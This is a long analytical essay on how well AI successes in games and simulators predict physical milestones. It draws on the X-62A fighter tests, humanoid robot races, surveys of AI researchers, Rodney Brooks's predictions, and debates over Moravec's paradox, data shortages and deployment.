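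The X-62A avoids this problem by not relying on the policy to be safe. Engineers can study the 200 limits and the recovery software in detail because neither changes when the policy does. But the last layer of protection is a pilot in the cockpit, and the uncrewed fighters these programmes are meant to support won't have one. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects its policies to enter operational testing or use within months. They could do so as assistants to a pilot, who can ignore bad advice, long before anyone certifies them to fly alone.

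## Dated forecasts and how they turned out

To predict when a physical milestone will follow a game milestone, a forecaster needs to know the usual lag between the two. The fighter tests provide several examples of this lag. Officials, AI researchers and the roboticist Rodney Brooks have also published dated forecasts, and the outcomes of some are now known.

### How long the real version took

The length of a lag depends on which two events mark its start and end. A strict rule would measure from the first time a program beats an expert human at a simulated version of a task to the first time a program does the same task on the real version of the same machine. Only the F-16 dogfights satisfy this rule. The table adds some looser pairs of events for comparison.

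| Game or simulated milestone | Physical event | Lag | Same task and machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated F-16 dogfight, August 2020 | A policy controls the X-62A, a modified F-16, December 2022 | 27 months | Same aircraft, but simulated opponents |
| Simulated F-16 dogfight, August 2020 | The X-62A dogfights a crewed F-16, September 2023 | 37 months | Yes |
| Simulated F-16 dogfight, August 2020 | The X-62A intercepts a jet with its own infrared sensor, April 2026 | 68 months | Same aircraft, different task |
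| Simulated F-16 dogfight, August 2020 | A policy flies a standard F-16, announced July 2026 | 71 months | Same aircraft, task not disclosed |
| Simulated F-16 dogfight, August 2020 | A program has a published winning record against pilots in real fighters | Over 6 years, still open | Yes |
| Gran Turismo, October 2021 | Swift beats champion drone racers, June 2022 | 8 months | No |
| Gran Turismo, October 2021 | Ace beats elite table tennis players, April 2025 | 42 months | No |
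| Dota 2, April 2019 | A robot hand turns a block, August 2018 | −8 months | No |
| Chess, May 1997 | Humanoid robots beat the football world champions | Over 29 years, still open | No |

Even for the strict pair, the lag depends on what the policy must do and in which aircraft. It is 27 months if controlling the aircraft is enough, and 37 months if the policy must also face a real opponent. If the X-62A doesn't count as an ordinary F-16, the lag until the standard F-16 flights is at most 71 months, because DARPA announced those flights without saying when they began.

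The lag depends even more on the starting point. It is about seven years if counted from ALPHA, the program that had won in a different simulator by 2016, seven and a half years from AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and 26 years from Deep Blue.

It is also unclear whether a program has beaten a pilot in real fighters. In the Associated Press article *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) wrote that some versions of the AI being tested on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". The article gives no scores and does not make clear whether the wins came in flight or in a simulator. If they came in flight, the lag was at most 45 months.

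No program seems to have beaten champions at drone racing or table tennis in a simulator first, so the table counts, somewhat arbitrarily, from Sony AI's win at Gran Turismo. Counting from AlphaGo instead lengthens Swift's lag from eight months to more than six years, and Ace's from three and a half years to nine.

Football cannot provide a proper pair of simulated and physical milestones. The first RoboCup had both a simulated league and a league for wheeled robots, but people do not play in the simulated league, so no program can beat them there.

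The lag can be decades longer when it is measured to a service instead of a demonstration. In his 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a Google self-driving car in 2012, and in 2026 its successor, Waymo, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. The lag after 1987 is zero, 25 or 39 years, depending on which of these events counts as the end. All the F-16 lags are measured to a demonstration.

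### The Pentagon's dates

On 9 September 2020, three weeks after the AlphaDogfight Trials final, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a Pentagon symposium that the simulations would lead to "a real-world competition involving full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024". *A Fighter Pilot Will Dogfight an AI-Controlled Jet in 2024, Esper Says* (2020) quotes his prepared remarks. Shephard Media, in *DoD looks beyond AlphaDogfight* (2020), took him to mean dogfights between AI-controlled aircraft and crewed fighters.

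On that reading, Esper was right with a few months to spare, since the first such dogfight took place in September 2023. On a stricter reading, it is hard to say whether he was right, because a competition normally has a result and the Air Force has published none.

The forecast is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests, because Esper ran the department that would carry out the tests. DARPA had begun its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019, before the first AlphaDogfight event, and had always planned to move from simulators to real aircraft. Esper was probably announcing a schedule, and he could help meet it by approving money, aircraft and flight time. An outsider who predicted the same date would deserve more credit, particularly if they had derived it from the 5–0 result. A 2021 DARPA presentation on the website of NDIA, a defence industry association, repeated Esper's sentence,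 so it does not count as a second forecast.

DARPA's schedule was more detailed, and its parts can be scored separately. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) reproduced a June 2021 summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the summary, DARPA aimed to test dogfights with subscale jets later that year and with full-scale jets in 2023 and 2024.

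DARPA held the full-scale dogfights when it had said it would, partly because it skipped the subscale dogfights it had planned to hold first. Skipping them saved a year or more, so the full-scale dogfights would otherwise have begun in late 2024 or later.

The F-16's 37-month lag may not be typical, because it was shortened by the US Air Force already owning the X-62A. A country without such an aircraft might have needed four years or more, even with equally good control policies. Bill Gray, the X-62A's chief test pilot, told Copp that until one actually flies, "it's all guesswork", so a delay in flight testing also delays what a programme can learn.

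Copp reported in May 2024 that the Air Force was planning more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028, a date that has not yet arrived. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said after his flight in the X-62A that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always have oversight when weapons were used.

Two prototypes for this fleet have flown since, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A two months later. That is reasonable progress towards 2028, but both "AI-enabled" and "operating" are loose terms. The Air Force could meet its date by putting an aircraft into service with a conventional autopilot that follows a human pilot's orders and calling it AI-enabled, without using anything like the X-62A's dogfighting policies. The date also depends on budgets and certification, which simulator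 results cannot speed up much.

### What AI researchers expected

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers about events that few of them control, whereas officials forecast their own programmes. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier surveys with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and introduces another with 1,580. AI Impacts collected the answers to that last survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

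The best-known question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the year by which respondents in each survey put the chance at 50%:

| Survey | Year of 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
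| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

Most of the game milestones after AlphaGo, from AlphaZero to the AlphaDogfight Trials, fall between the first two surveys, but the expected date moved by only two years in that time. It moved by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between them. AI researchers as a group do not seem to have treated victories in games as a reason to expect machines to match people at everything much sooner, but they did change their forecasts at about the time that language models improved.

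This evidence is only suggestive, because each survey had different respondents and "every task" includes far more than physical work. Researchers might also have already expected the game results, in which case they had no reason to change their forecasts.

The 2016 survey is the most useful for checking specific physical forecasts, because ten years have passed since it was done. Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the median forecast of how many years it would take for each of 32 tasks to become feasible. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* later looked back at the survey. The table lists three of the physical tasks and one about Go, with the wording shortened.

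| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Implied date | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but apparently no public test shows one doing it as well and as fast |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | Robots have built small brick structures, far short of "any set" |
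| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Arguably done in April 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years | About 2034 | Open |

The Go forecast was about a program that learns from a human lifetime's worth of games, which for a professional is perhaps 50,000, a tiny fraction of what KataGo has used. The researchers knew that AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a few months before the survey, but it had not met this condition. Physical robots need to learn from few attempts because they cannot practise millions of times, so a program that met the Go condition would be better news for robotics than AlphaGo was.

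### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Two races in Beijing are relevant to the running forecast. In April 2025 humanoid robots ran a half-marathon alongside people, in a separate lane. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes and needed several battery changes, while the fastest man took little more than an hour. Most of the 21 robots failed to finish. After this race, a forecaster might well have thought 2028 too optimistic.

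A year later a robot built by the phone maker Honor, which navigated without remote control, won the same event in about 50 minutes. The human world record is about 57 minutes. The winner's average speed had risen from 8 to 25 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a robot covers five kilometres in 12 minutes, and the best human time for that distance on the road is 12 minutes 49 seconds.

The race matches the survey's wording closely but not exactly. The robot ran a longer distance and did not have to compete in the same lane as the fastest runners, though a shorter course seems unlikely to have helped the human runners. If the result counts, it came about two years before the median forecast, while the laundry milestone is more than four years late.

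The researchers expected laundry folding first, then Lego, then running, but running came first. This is probably because simulated training has worked much better for walking robots than for robots that handle household objects. In 2016 few people had reason to know how large this difference would be. Game victories gave no sign of it, because none of the games that machines had won closely resembles running or folding.

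Missing its median date does not necessarily make the laundry forecast a failure. A forecaster sees an even chance that the event will happen by the median date, so good medians should turn out too early about half the time. If the three physical forecasts were perfectly calibrated and independent, all three events would happen after their median dates one time in eight. Two late and one early is one of the two most likely results.

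The survey also defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. A race can prove that a task is feasible, but the lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because perhaps no well-funded laboratory has seriously tried to, for example, fold shirts as fast as shop staff do.

### How wording and arithmetic move a survey's date

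The researchers' dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, the median was 45 years for machines to outperform people at all tasks, but 120 years for the automation of all human jobs. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey had a similar gap, with 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but the people who ran the survey do not know why it is so wide. A four-year miss on laundry is therefore little evidence of whether researchers understand robots, since a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years.

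The median also depends on how analysts calculate it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then has to choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

Suppose that one researcher sees an even chance of a laundry robot within 5 years and another within 45. Let the chance that the robot has not yet arrived halve every 5 years for the first and every 45 years for the second. Averaging their two dates gives 25 years. Averaging their probabilities instead means solving

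½ × 2^(−*t*/5) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/45) = ½

which gives *t* ≈ 12.5 years. The same two answers produce forecasts a factor of two apart, because the optimist alone supplies most of the probability in the early years.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues compared participation across groups in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes response bias less of a concern for that year. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its sample.

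Although the results were published late, the respondents answered before either Beijing race, before Ace played its 2025 matches and before MonoRace won in Abu Dhabi, so none of those events could have influenced their forecasts. By contrast, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, lists three digital milestones first in its summary: building a payment site, writing a convincing pop song and fine-tuning a language model. Respondents gave each at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028. These forecasts are useful for software, but less so for physical tasks such as laundry, which require more than software.

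### RoboCup and Rodney Brooks

In 1997, RoboCup's founders set a target of beating the football world champions by 2050, and 29 of those 53 years have passed. According to Robohub, only a handful of laboratories could design a walking humanoid when the target was set. RoboCup added humanoid leagues in 2003, and at first the robots nearly always fell over when they kicked the ball. By 2016, many laboratories had teams of five or six humanoids.

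Tournament results don't clearly show whether the target is on schedule, because the organisers make the rules harder each year. In 2015 they replaced the green carpet with artificial turf and made the ball and goalposts white, which made it harder for the robots to stand up and find the goal. A team might improve a good deal and still look worse than the year before. The fast humanoids in Beijing make the physical side of the target more plausible, but they ran without opponents challenging them for a ball.

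Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners and has built humanoids since 1992, predicts when robots will do useful work. He made his first list of predictions on 1 January 2018, less than two years after AlphaGo's victory, and has promised to check his predictions every year until 2050. Most of those on the first list give a year before which he did not expect something to happen. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) scored several of them ahead of time.

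| Prediction for robots | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 for deployed systems | Correct, since there is no plausible demonstration yet |
| Help elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, since robots cannot reliably do even one |
| Find their way around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration yet |
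| Have dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Open |

These were good calls at a time when many people expected faster progress. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Somebody who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would have a perfect record so far without giving us any useful information. Brooks himself writes that he has been a little too optimistic overall and that the care robot is much further away than 2028. His forecast for hands is more informative because it also has a latest date.

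He also decides what counts as fulfilling a prediction. In 2025 he began to mark events that resemble a prediction but fall short of what companies had promised, such as robotaxis that sometimes need instructions from a remote worker. The distinction is sensible, but a forecaster who judges his own predictions could use it to explain away a miss. In at least one case he made his own prediction more likely to fail. He had predicted no driverless taxi services in 50 large US cities before 2028, and he now counts services that use remote help.

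In March 2025 Brooks added a forecast that humanoids' dexterity in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical systems. The Beijing races do not contradict this, since running requires neither dexterous hands nor contact with people. But he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so he and a humanoid company could easily disagree in 2036 about who was right. His own company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge.

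Forecasting platforms try to avoid such disputes by setting detailed conditions. For example, the Metaculus question about the first general AI system requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from human instructions, which is much easier to check than "pathetic". However, the same system must also pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. No system can pass all the tests before one can assemble the car, so the forecast gives only a latest date for the physical task.

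### Few lags, and mostly the short ones

Suppose, generously, that all the lags came from one distribution and were independent. The next lag would then be equally likely to take any place in the order from shortest to longest. With *n* past lags, the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest of them is

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With three past lags, the chance that the next one falls between the shortest and the longest is 50%, and a forecaster needs nine lags to reach 80%. The F-16 entries count as fewer than three independent lags because they share a starting event, an air force and mostly a single aircraft, so a delay to one would probably have delayed the others. If they are treated as one case, a forecaster can conclude only that the next lag is as likely to be longer as shorter.

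A bigger problem is that people write about the simulated successes that led to real ones, so pairs without a real success yet are left out of the record. Suppose a large number of simulated victories all happened six years ago, their real counterparts take 15 years on average, and each counterpart that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year. By now 33% of the counterparts would have arrived, after an average of 2.8 years. Anyone who averaged only the finished pairs would underestimate the average wait by a factor of more than five.

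The correction is to count the waiting time of unfinished pairs as well. Under the same assumption, the best estimate of the average lag is

total years waited, finished or not / number of finished pairs

For every 100 pairs in the example, 33 have waited 2.8 years and 67 have waited six, a total of about 494 years. Dividing by 33 gives 15 years, the correct answer.

The real list is too short for the method to give a reliable estimate. The F-16 dogfight alone gives an average lag of three years. Adding football, which is counted from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and is still unfinished, raises the estimate to 32 years, and nobody has a principled way to decide whether football belongs on the list.

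## How forecasters argue from games to the physical world

Forecasters mostly rely on general arguments about which tasks are hard for machines, how fast machines improve and how long a working machine takes to spread, because there are so few completed lags to average. The best known of these arguments came from a roboticist.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave the example of two desk-sized computers built at his own university, Carnegie Mellon, which played chess as well as the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves. Any robot of the time that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

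His explanation is evolutionary:

1. Our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has organised large parts of the brain efficiently for these tasks.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it.
3. Machines catch up with people sooner at things people do badly.
4. Therefore machines will match people at reasoning, including chess, well before they match them at perception and movement.

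If this is right, a victory at chess is no sign that a physical milestone is near. But the argument predicts only the order in which milestones arrive, so Moravec used computing power to estimate dates. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was about equal to a person at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, so at that rate the gap would close in 40 years, in 2031. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled a similar forecast from the 1988 book, that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years.

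Some of his intermediate dates have passed. He expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. Fortune (2025) reported that many humanoids could do backflips but still struggled with stairs or with picking up a glass of water. He also expected robots to start rehearsing their tasks in simulation between 2020 and 2030. OpenAI's robot hand had learned that way by 2018, although engineers built its simulator, whereas Moravec imagined a robot that could model whatever room it was in. Even though he had formulated the paradox himself, he was at least 15 years too early about household robots.

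### Erdil's order of automation

Ege Erdil used evolution to predict the order in which AI will automate tasks, in a December 2024 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He thought that the age of a skill could not be the whole explanation. Basic communication is old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

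1. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by his estimate, 250,000 times less. Evolution therefore can't have specified the connections, and must have worked on the brain's overall design and its way of learning.
2. It improved these most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, above all perception and movement.
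3. Leading AI systems already have about as much computing power as a brain, and far more data. Where they still do worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms.
4. Therefore AI will first automate tasks that evolution did little to optimise and for which training data are plentiful.

As a rough test, Erdil also suggested that AI should automate a task earlier when there is a larger gap between the median person and the best among people with the same amount of training. He reasoned that such people should differ little in skills that evolution has optimised heavily. He expected AI to automate abstract research, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

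His criteria conflict for dogfighting. Fighter pilots should be hard to replace because they depend on eyesight and quick control. But humans didn't evolve to fly, and equally trained pilots probably differ considerably in skill, both of which should make automation easier. Drone racing, table tennis and backflips are similar, and machines became good at all three while they were still slow at laundry. The test based on variation between people therefore works better for these cases than the general rule that machines master perception and movement last, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

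Running is hard to reconcile with either Moravec's or Erdil's argument. It is far older than skilled manual work and mattered at least as much for survival, so evolution should have made it harder for robots to match than manual skill. Yet a humanoid robot beat the human record time for a half-marathon in April 2026, while no robot hand comes close to matching a human one.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to the US labour market. He had three AI models score about 19,000 work tasks for variation between people, available data, dependence on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, technical and scientific jobs ranked as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. This closely matches Erdil's order. However, the scores measure what the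 theory implies about each task, not whether machines have since taken it over. Schaal also acknowledges that software examples in his instructions to the models may have pushed the scores in the expected direction.

Measurements of progress are better evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tracks the time horizon of AI systems, meaning how long a task can take a human before a system's success rate falls to 50%. In software, mathematics and science questions, the horizon doubled every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure differently, it doubled about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every four months would multiply a horizon by about 33,000, while doubling every 20 months would multiply it by eight.

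This fits Erdil's order, but it also fits a simpler theory that progress is fast wherever a computer can check the answers. METR also found that systems operating a computer through its screen had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but that these were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Some weaknesses in perception may therefore cause only a short delay. If robots took over plumbing while AI still could not do routine research, that would be strong evidence against Erdil's theory, but nothing in 2025 or 2026 suggested that outcome.

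### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. He thinks it reflects which tasks researchers choose to work on. The many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, interest nobody. Researchers also tend to avoid the many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they make no progress on them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and anyone who looks only at those will find that what is hard for one is easy for the other.

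This kind of selection can have a large effect. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, so that difficulty for people says nothing about difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and machines differ, but only ten of each of the other two kinds, the correlation between the two difficulties among the discussed tasks is

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82

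Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and failed in open ones. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until around 2012, when deep learning produced a breakthrough using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. A forecaster who trusts the paradox may therefore worry too much about superhuman reasoning and too little about a sudden advance in robotics.

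The best reply is that a forecaster doesn't need a law about all possible tasks. Someone who asks when robots will do housework has already picked a task that people do well, and only wants to know whether an AI's victory at chess brings it closer. One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* gave a reason to think it doesn't. A chess position fits into 32 bytes (four bits for each of the 64 squares), but no practical amount of data fully describes the physical state of a flower.

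Some evidence on the correlation now exists, though only for language models. *CogToM* (2026) tested how well they reason about other people's minds, and compared their accuracy on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. The two figures were similar for most tasks, which supports Narayanan. But on some tasks the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged only 30% to 80%, and scored lowest on tasks about perception, which looks more like Moravec's paradox. Expert agreement is only a rough measure of difficulty, since two people can both find a question hard and still give the same answer.

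Narayanan's own distinction between closed and open domains seems to predict robot milestones better than the argument from evolution does. Drone races and table tennis matches have fixed rules, a limited space and a clear score, and machines beat champions or professionals at both in 2025 and 2026. On this view, a dogfight under test rules should follow the games fairly soon, and an air war much later. The robots that tidied kitchens in unfamiliar homes in 2025 still made mistakes, but they count somewhat against this view because that task is very open.

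### Trends and first principles

To estimate when machines will be able to do a task, forecasters either extend a measured trend until it reaches the target, or reason from first principles about what the task requires and when those requirements will be met. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends are often more reliable for tasks machines can already do to some extent, and first principles for tasks they can't do at all.

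He gives several examples of people whose forecasts relied too much on what AI could do at the time. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be limited to tasks for which a programmer could write rules, just as deep learning was making such rules unnecessary. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming and answering questions.

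Even where a trend exists, the forecaster has to choose which curve to fit. The winning drones in the autonomous races of 2016, 2017 and 2018 reached 0.6, 0.7 and 2.0 metres a second. A straight line through these speeds reaches MonoRace's 28.2 metres a second in about 2055. An exponential curve reaches it in 2022, when Swift flew at 22 metres a second. The exponential forecast is much closer to what happened, but the same curve has drones flying at about seven times the speed of sound by 2030. No one in 2018 could have known from the data alone which curve to use, or when to stop using it.

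First principles leave even more to the forecaster. Erdil's rough estimate for human-level AI assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take a total of between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ computing operations, with each power of ten equally likely. He expects the total spent so far to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That covers three of the 15 powers of ten and gives

3 / 15 = 20%

which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He then says the true figure should be higher, because engineers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. If the upper limit were 10³⁶ instead, the same method would give 50% before halving. The estimate also covers only what a brain does, so a forecaster has to add separate estimates for hands, batteries and permission to fly.

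Recent results in robotics support Erdil's warning about present abilities. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Brooks's company Robust AI, published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected the hardest to take a year to 18 months. Within months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. But reasoning from first principles did no better, since Erdil himself had expected tasks like these to resist automation. METR also found exponential or faster growth in every domain it examined, as a forecaster who relies on trends would hope.

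### A forecast made in August 2020

Suppose that, just after the AlphaDogfight final, a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a learned policy will fly a full-size fighter in a dogfight against a crewed one by the end of 2024. No policy has yet flown such a dogfight, even badly, so the forecaster has no trend to extend. The probabilities that follow are illustrative.

The simplest forecast uses only the 5–0 result. If every win rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a program that has won *w* of *n* fights wins the next one with probability

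(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = 6/7 ≈ 86%

An estimate of 86% is reasonable for the chance that Heron's program would beat the same pilot a sixth time in the same simulator. But it doesn't account for the date or the aircraft, so a forecaster who gives 86% for the real dogfight is assuming that everything else the forecast depends on is certain.

The alternative is to split the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, where each one assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

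| Step | What has to happen by the end of 2024 | Illustrative probability | Forecast if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | DARPA keeps paying for the programme | 80% | 38% |
| Control | A policy can fly a real fighter through hard manoeuvres | 85% | 36% |
| Sensing | The policy learns where its opponent is, by data link if necessary | 90% | 34% |
| Safety approval | Officials let the policy manoeuvre close to a crewed aircraft | 50% | 61% |

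0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 31%

Safety approval dominates. Making it certain would double the forecast, while making any other step certain would add less than eight percentage points.

The 5–0 result mainly affects the control step. A forecaster who raised control from 70% to 85% after the Trials would raise the whole forecast from 25% to 31%. Facts about institutions matter more. DARPA's programme had been running since 2019, and the Air Force already owned the aircraft now called the X-62A, which had a safety system from the 1990s. If the forecaster also raised funding to 95% and safety approval to 80% because of these facts, the whole forecast would be 58%.

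If the policy must find its opponent with its own sensors, sensing becomes the step that limits the forecast most. A 30% chance that sensing works lowers the original forecast to 10%. The forecast would return to 34% if sensing were certain to work, but would rise only to 20% if safety approval were certain.

The first event happened in September 2023, and the second had not publicly happened by the end of 2024. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

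| Forecast | Dogfight with a data link | Dogfight with the policy's own sensors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 5–0 result alone | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| From the four steps | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The forecaster who relies on the 5–0 score does better on the event that happened, but has to give both events 86%, because the score of a simulated fight doesn't distinguish between them. The totals can't prove that multiplying is the better method, since anyone who picks illustrative numbers in 2026 already knows what happened.

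A well-known weakness of multiplying probabilities is that a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely, even if each step is probable. The list may also omit shortcuts, such as DARPA's decision to skip its tests on small aircraft. Forecasters usually address this by using few steps and asking at each one how else the programme might get past it.

Later tests give mixed support for treating control and sensing as separate steps. The X-62A flew a real dogfight in 2023 but did not intercept an aircraft using its own sensor until April 2026. The Gripen E's first trials, in 2025, included both control and sensing.

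### The data argument

Lambert and many roboticists think that a shortage of data is what mainly holds robots back. The argument has three premises:

1. Programs that won at games learned from enormous numbers of trials, which cost only computing time.
2. Physical trials are slow and costly, and can wreck the machine.
3. Nobody can collect robot experience from the web, as AI companies did with text.

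It follows that physical milestones will come much later than game milestones, at a pace set by how fast people can gather data.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox mostly to a shortage of data. People don't write instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everybody can do it and nobody can describe it. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks that even unlimited video would not be enough, because it doesn't record touch or force. He calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

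The first reply is that fast simulators weaken the second premise. OpenAI's robot hand got 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, and humanoid robots have learned to walk in 15 minutes. The reply holds where the simulator is good. It is especially strong for flight, where about 50 seconds of real flying was enough to correct Swift's simulator. It is much weaker for soft objects such as wet sponges and socks, which are harder to simulate.

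For those, the reply is to share data between tasks. Physical Intelligence had already trained a general model on data from many robots and tasks, and for most of Holson's challenges it added less than nine hours of new data each. It reports that the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model trained on the same new data, but without the earlier robot training, never succeeded, so most of what the robots needed seems to have come from other tasks. Holson had thought that keys and peanut butter would require force sensors. The robots had none, but they could apparently judge force by using cameras near the fingers to see how the rubber and the bread deformed. That counts against Brooks's argument about touch, at least for these tasks.

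A success rate of 52% is still far too low for a product, and Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Starting from nine hours, four steps require 90,000 hours, or about 45 people each operating a robot for a year. A well-funded company could afford that. Six steps require nine million hours, or 4,500 people for a year, and at that scale a lot depends on whether robots already at work can supply the data, as Lambert hopes. Nobody knows how many steps separate a demonstration from a useful household robot.

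Holson has since published a harder set of challenges. The data argument will look weak, even for housework, if robots complete this set as quickly as the earlier one with no more data for each task, and strong if success rates stay near 50% despite much more data.

Engineers can simulate a fighter aircraft well, but nobody has data on how an enemy will fly, jam or deceive in the next war, and air forces are unlikely to pool the data they do have. Self-play is the obvious substitute, but it has limits. KataGo, a Go program trained through self-play, lost games to an unfamiliar strategy.

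### The deployment argument

Brooks and Narayanan argue that forecasters pay too much attention to demonstrations. A demonstration only has to work under conditions its engineers chose, while a product has to work almost everywhere and needs factories, maintenance, regulators' approval and customers willing to change their habits. Meeting these requirements has usually taken decades, so even a correct forecast of a demonstration is little help in predicting when the technology will be widely used.

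Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He expects software to take another twenty years or more to spread, hardware to take longer, and a technology to reshape the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds that work he did 40 years ago, in a field now central to drones, took about 30 years to start becoming practical. Narayanan points out that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. He concludes that society does not need to predict breakthroughs, because their slow spread leaves time to react.

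Self-driving cars provided evidence for both sides in 2025 and 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and Brooks counts three groups of people who help its cars when they get stuck. But Waymo also planned to expand from five major US cities to ten in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 50 cities in 2029. A technology can stay in a few places for decades and then spread quickly, so the long wait since the first demonstrations doesn't mean that further expansion will be slow.

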